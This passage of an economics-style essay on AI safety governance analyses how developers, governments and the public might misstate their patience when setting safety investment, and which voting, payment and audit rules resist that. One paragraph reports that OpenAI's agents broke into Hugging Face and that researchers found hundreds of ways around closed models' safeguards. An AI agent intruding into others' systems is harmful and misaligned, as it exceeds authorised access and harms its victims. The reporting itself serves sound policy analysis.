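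Liability is an alternative to controlling entry. *The Suicide Region* (2025) calculates how much of the cost of ruin companies must bear before waiting becomes worthwhile again. Since a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it, a law would have to require insurance or a deposit in advance. Large deposits would again favour established companies.

Critics have good reason to suspect companies that ask for such rules, and the Trump administration was suspicious when companies sought an antitrust exemption. Bueno de Mesquita offers another explanation, that common rules relieve companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can have both motives, so the content of a proposal is better evidence of motive than its supporters' statements. A company seeking protection from competition would prefer a fixed number of licences, high entry costs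 and a say in who gets in. A company seeking relief from the race would accept limits on its own research and let an independent body admit newcomers on equal terms.

Opposition to entry rules also comes from companies with money at stake. FuneralAI recounts in the Chinese blog post *Open Models are the United Front of AI* that the American government considered restricting the use of open models after the release of Kimi K3. More than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open models, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which sells chips to those who run such models. The government did not ban K3.

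The critics also have a safety argument. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article reports that researchers found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, though the models' developers can still fix these flaws. Entry rules that removed open models altogether would therefore deprive defenders of a useful tool, and would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded.

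## Misreporting of time preferences

The rules for setting an investment share or paying an impatient actor use each actor's discount factor. An independent body can inspect a company's accounts and count its chips, but it can't observe how much the company cares about next year. The simplest approach is to ask, but an actor may gain by answering falsely if the answer affects its share or payment.

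### How a false statement changes the investment share

Suppose, as before, that all three actors enjoy the same benefit and the group invests a constant share s of the yearly yield. Apart from a constant, actor i values this policy at

ln(1 − s) + [αδ_i / (1 − αδ_i)] × ln s

As s rises, the first term falls because less of each year's yield is left to use, and the second term rises because later yields grow. Their sum peaks at s = αδ_i, the share the actor would choose alone, and declines on both sides. With α = 0.5, that share is 40% for the developers, 47.5% for the government and 49% for the public.

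If everyone tells the truth, the time-consistent social optimum is 45.8%, which is higher than the developers want. They can lower it to exactly 40% by reporting a discount factor of 0.24 instead of 0.80. This gives them the equivalent of 1.1% more benefit every year, while the government loses the equivalent of 2.1% and the public 2.8%.

| Who lies | Developers state | Government states | Public states | Investment share |
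|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 45.8% |
| Developers | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 40.0% |
| Public | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 46.2% |
| Everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40.0% |

The public gains much less than the developers do from being the only one to lie. The planner averages the actors' values of 1 / (1 − αδ), which can range from 1 to 2 when α is 0.5. The public's true value is 1.96, so it can raise its reported value only to 2, while the developers can lower theirs from 1.67 to 1.

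When everyone exaggerates, no actor can do better by changing its own statement. The developers have their ideal share, and the public and the government want more but have already stated the maximum. The developers get their ideal share only because of the numbers in the example. If the planner rejected any factor below 0.5, the share would be 43.8%. At α = 0.9, exaggeration raises investment from 84.2% to 85.5%, with the developers stating 0, the public 1 and the government 0.996.

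That 85.5% is the government's ideal share. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, explain why such results are typical. When a group sets a single quantity by averaging its members' proposals and every member wants a different amount, all members, with at most one exception, have a reason to propose an extreme. If there is an exception, that member gets exactly the amount it wants.

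### Choosing the middle statement

The developers' lie works because it moves an average. Suppose the group instead asks each actor for its ideal share and adopts the middle one, as in the yearly vote. The share is then the government's 47.5%, and no actor can gain by lying. The developers want a lower share, but stating 10% instead of 40% leaves the middle one unchanged, and stating more than 47.5% could only raise it. The public can't raise it by exaggerating either. The developers and the public can't gain by colluding, because they want to move the share in opposite directions.

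*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers actors who each state only their ideal option and like other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. It shows that if a rule treats the actors alike, gives none of them a reason to misreport, and never picks an option when another would be better for everyone, then it must choose the median of the stated ideals and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than actors.

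With three actors, the group can therefore add two ballots. If it sets both at 48.1%, the constant share that planners with equal weights would prefer, the median becomes 48.1% and still nobody gains by lying. But someone must choose these fixed ballots before the actors submit theirs, and the 48.1% depends on the discount factors that the group is trying to learn. A bad guess does limited harm. If the group set both ballots at 60%, the result would be 49%, the highest share that any actor wants.

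Moulin's result covers a single quantity. When people vote over whole plans, every plan can lose to some other plan. Even within one year's budget, the median votes for tests, training and incident reporting may not add up to the total. Puppe and Rollmann study a rule that scales the medians up or down to fit. In one of their examples, five people divide 100 units between three projects, and one of them wants a split of 20, 20 and 60. Honest votes produce 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but this person can get the split they want by voting for 35, 35 and 30.

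The rule was also tested in a laboratory, where groups of five voted on three projects. No participant managed to exploit an opportunity of this kind. Under averaging, people voted for extremes whenever it was easy to see that this was their best strategy. The adjusted median gave the groups significantly higher total welfare, although many participants did not vote honestly under that rule either. Honest votes often had no advantage over other votes that led to the same result, so a group can't rely on the ballots for accurate information about its members' patience.

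### Splitting one actor into several

The median protects against false statements, but participants can still manipulate it by registering extra identities. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives an example with three voters who want 1, 2 and 3. The median is 2, but if the voter who wants 1 registers two extra identities, the votes become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median falls to 1. In the running example, the developers could register as three companies and reduce the investment share from 47.5% to 40%.

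Todo and colleagues prove that only one kind of rule resists this while keeping the properties that Moulin required. Under this rule, the group fixes a target in advance. If the target lies between the lowest and highest stated ideals, the group adopts the target. Otherwise, it adopts the stated ideal closest to the target. With a target of 48.1%, the developers gain nothing from extra companies, because the public still wants more than the target.

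The drawback is that the actors' statements matter only if everyone agrees that the target is too high or too low, so any dispute moves to the choice of target. A group that wants the statements to have more influence could give each class of actor a fixed share of the votes, so that three developers count no more than one. It would have to decide which companies belong to which class, and a developer could try to pass off a friendly organisation as a representative of the public.

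### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile without fixing a target. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Each actor states what each option is worth to it, the group picks the option with the highest total, and an actor whose statement changes the decision pays for the loss this causes the others.

The earlier project costs 120 units today and gives each actor 100 units in ten years. If the three split the cost evenly, the public gains 41.7 units in today's terms and the government gains 19.9, while the developers lose 29.3. The total is positive, so the project goes ahead. It would not go ahead without the public, because the other two together lose 9.4. The public therefore pays 9.4 on top of its share of the cost and still gains 32.3. It can't reduce this payment by lying, because the amount depends only on what the others report.

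The 9.4 units have to leave the group. If the developers received half of the public's payment, they could gain by stating a loss of 60 instead of 29.3. The project would still go ahead, but the public would pay 40.1, and the developers would collect 20.1 instead of 4.7. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* recounts a general proof by Green and Laffont from 1977 that no rule of this kind always balances its budget if the actors' preferences can vary widely enough. The group could send the surplus to an outside charity, but that money would not pay for safety work that the group wants.

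Actors can also collude. If the government states a gain of 30 instead of 19.9, the project passes even without the public, so the public pays nothing, and the lie costs the government nothing. *Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows that no adjustment to the payments prevents all such collusion. The public could also avoid the payment on its own by registering as two actors that each state a gain of 20.9, since the project would then pass even if either one were left out. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo discuss the same weakness in auctions.

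Unequal patience causes a further problem if payments are delayed, because a promise to pay in ten years costs the public far more in today's terms than it is worth to the developers. *Revenue maximization with heterogeneous discounting* (Correa, Escobar and Perlroth, 2018) points out that actors with different discount rates cannot transfer welfare one for one through delayed payments. The standard payment rules assume that they can, so the group should collect its payments immediately.

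Actors who cannot exchange money can trade away future influence instead. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that makes a joint decision every period, with each member's preferred action changing at random. In the best scheme, a member who claims an extreme preference gets more influence over the current decision and less over later ones. If the members are very patient, the results come close to what they could achieve with full information, but the scheme always ends with one member making every decision. The members in this model are equally patient. If their patience differed, the developers would probably give up their future influence first, because they care least about later decisions.

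### Screening by delay

A body can also learn how patient actors are by offering them a choice of payment dates. Suppose each actor can take either 100 units now or 130 in two years. The later payment is worth 83 units today to an actor as impatient as the developers, 117 to one as patient as the government and 125 to one as patient as the public. Only the first would take the 100 units now. The public would lose 25 units by pretending to be impatient, so its choice is more informative than a statement of its preferences.

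Such offers may cost more than the information is worth. *Intertemporal Allocation with Unknown Discounting* (Burkett and Woodward, 2024) considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good or how patient the buyer is. The seller could charge a high price now and a lower price later, so that patient buyers wait. Under some technical conditions, this brings no extra revenue if more patient buyers also tend to value the good more, because the discount goes to buyers who would have paid the full price.

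Suppose the joint evaluation team sells tests to companies. Half have no use for a late test and would pay 1 unit for an early one. The other half are patient and do not mind waiting. Some of these patient companies value a test at 1 unit, and the rest value it at 0.5. If the team offers late tests at 0.5, it earns 0.5 from every patient company. If it sells only early tests at 1, it earns 1 from each patient company that values a test at 1 and nothing from the rest. Offering late tests therefore earns more only if fewer than half of the patient companies value a test at 1.

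Burkett and Woodward find that a seller who doesn't know how buyers' patience and value are related may best guard against the worst case by selling everything at once. The seller's records will then contain no evidence about buyers' patience, so the seller still won't know how the two are related.

Correa and colleagues model the opposite case, in which the seller knows how patient the buyers are but not how much they value the good, and buyers pay on delivery. If the seller is more patient than the buyers, it gains by making low bidders wait. A patient public body could likewise use delay to get more money from impatient developers, but it would already have to know their discount rates. Neither model includes the risk that the company will keep using an unchecked AI model while the evaluation team holds back a test.

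### When nobody knows how patient the others are

Private discount factors can also undermine cooperation without a planner. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) analyses two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who has been cheated never cooperates again.

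Cheating a cooperative partner brings 1 extra unit now and costs 2 in every later round. If both players know each other's discount factor, they can therefore cooperate whenever both factors are at least 1/3. If the factors are private, a player must also consider that the other may not cooperate at all, in which case trying to cooperate costs 1 unit in the first round. Maor and Solan show that a pattern of cooperation is stable under three conditions:

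- Every player who cooperates has a discount factor of at least 1/3.
- Every player who cooperates believes that the other will do so with a probability of at least (1 − δ) / (2δ).
- Every player who does not cooperate believes that this probability is no higher than (1 − δ) / (2δ), since otherwise that player would do better to cooperate.

A patient player needs less confidence in the other player, because the possible gain lasts longer. Likewise, in the earlier contribution game, if cheating is discovered after a year, an actor contributes if it thinks the chance that both others will contribute is at least 3(1 − δ) / δ.

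| Actor | Confidence needed in Maor and Solan's game | Confidence needed in the contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (0.80) | 12.5% | 75% |
| Government (0.95) | 2.6% | 16% |
| Public (0.98) | 1.0% | 6% |

The developers meet the patience threshold of 0.75 for the contribution game, but a 30% chance that a short-sighted minister will refuse to pay is enough to make them refuse too.

Two players may fail to cooperate even when both know that both are patient enough. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player knows the other's discount factor to within a small margin, with higher and lower values equally likely. A player whose factor is just above 1/3 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's is below 1/3. That player would need to be nearly certain of the other's cooperation, so refuses to cooperate. Players with slightly higher factors also refuse, because they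 expect those just below them to refuse. The same reasoning applies to successively higher factors up to 1/2, where an even chance that the other will cooperate is enough.

For example, if the margin of error is 0.01, two players with discount factors of 0.40 know that both factors exceed 1/3, and each knows that the other knows this. But after seven steps of "the other may think I am slightly less patient", the reasoning reaches a hypothetical player below 1/3, and cooperation fails. A reliable public measurement would work better than accurate private estimates, because each player would know what the other had seen.

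An early sacrifice can sometimes provide that evidence. In another example, one player has a discount factor of 1/2 and the other has either 1/2 or 1/4, with the lower value more likely. They cannot start by cooperating, but the second player can cooperate alone in the first round, giving up 1 unit to show patience, and both can cooperate from then on. For a player with a factor of 1/2, this is worth 3 units in total, compared with 2 for never cooperating. The signal is believable because a player with a factor of 1/4 who copied it and then cheated would get at most 1.08, less than the 1.33 from never cooperating.

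The developers therefore have conflicting reasons to lie. They want the planner to think they are impatient, so that it lowers the investment share, but they want their partners to think they are patient enough to keep an agreement. If the planner and the partners relied on the same public statement, a developer that stated 0.24 would also be telling its partners that it falls far below the threshold of 0.75, so it would have more to lose from this lie.

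### Evidence from behaviour

Past choices are harder to fake than statements, but they do not reveal one fixed discount factor. Burkett and Woodward cite research showing that the same person's discount rates can vary between goods. Correa and colleagues cite an estimate that customers of telecommunication services have a discount factor of about 0.9 per week. This compounds to about 0.004 over a year, which would mean that these customers place almost no value on anything a year away. A company's choices about phone contracts or office leases may be equally poor evidence of how it values safety work.

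Banking offers a precedent for replacing statements with evidence. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate based on what banks said it would cost them to borrow from one another. In its report on false submissions, the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, distinguished between low rates that a bank submitted to avoid bad press and rates that it adjusted at traders' request. AI developers could likewise overstate their patience to look responsible or understate it to save money. The Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published* set out a reform plan that required banks to support their submissions with evidence of relevant transactions.

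For safety investment, one such transaction would be paying in advance. Suppose a developer owes 1 unit a year for ten years, starting now, but can pay all 10 units immediately.

| Patience | Value today of the ten yearly payments | Extra cost of paying everything now |
|---|---|---|
| As the developers (0.80) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| As the government (0.95) | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| As the public (0.98) | 9.1 | 0.9 |

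If a safety body offered a benefit worth 3 units to anyone who paid in advance, the two more patient types would accept and the least patient would not. But an impatient company that can borrow cheaply could also accept, because the loan would spread the cost over the ten years. Its choice would reflect its borrowing costs more than its patience. A company could also prepay a subsidiary that returns the money, or hand over machines it expects to become obsolete. The payment is better evidence of patience if it goes to an independent body, in cash or in compute that the company could otherwise sell.

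A company's pay schedules provide evidence about how patient its managers are. A manager as impatient as the developers would want a bonus about three times as large in return for waiting five years, whereas one as patient as the public would want only 11% more. Managers who accept long delays for little extra pay are probably patient. However, they may have received a higher salary in return or borrowed against the bonus, and the contract may let them collect it early if they leave. An auditor would need to see the whole contract, and would still learn little about how patient the company's owners are.

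An audit can show how much compute a developer gives to safety work, but the developer can inflate the figure by labelling product testing as safety research or by running safety jobs mainly during the audit. Random checks and a year-round log would make both harder. Even an accurate log does not measure patience directly, because a patient developer may invest little if it expects its rivals to benefit or overtake it.

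### Lying about patience, risk and cost

An actor's ideal share is α × δ, so the same share can come from impatience or from a belief that returns to safety work diminish quickly. For example, a company as patient as the public would want the same 40% as the developers if it believed that α was 0.41. An auditor who sees only the 40% can't tell whether it comes from impatience or from that belief.

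A voting rule can stop actors from misrepresenting their own preferences, but it can't correct false information that shapes other actors' preferences. Under the median rule, the developers gain nothing by falsely stating a low discount factor. But if they mislead the government and the public about returns, persuading them that α is 0.42 instead of 0.5, the government's ideal share falls from 47.5% to 40%, and the developers get what they want from an honest vote.

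Claims about risk cause similar confusion. A developer who says that new models will soon make a safety programme useless may believe it, rightly or wrongly, or may be using it as an excuse.

Comparing projects that pay off at different times can help to distinguish a false discount factor from a false estimate of cost or risk. Suppose a safety test costs 1 unit now and saves the developers 1.30 units in a year. If their true annual discount factor is 0.80, the saving is worth 1.04 units today, so they should approve the test. They could justify refusing by stating a factor of 0.75, a cost of 1.05 units or a 5% chance that the test will fail. For a project that pays off in ten years, the false discount factor would cut the stated value by 48%, while overstating the cost or risk by 5% would still change the comparison of value and cost by only about 5%. A body that collects figures for several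 projects can therefore check whether one explanation fits all of them.

The developers could avoid this test by inventing a different excuse for each project. The body can make that harder by requiring them to state one discount factor for all projects before they see the list, and then checking their other claims separately. It can check costs against competing bids and invoices, and compare forecasts of test failures and incident rates with what happens, although it will learn little about the chance of a rare catastrophe from a few years of results.
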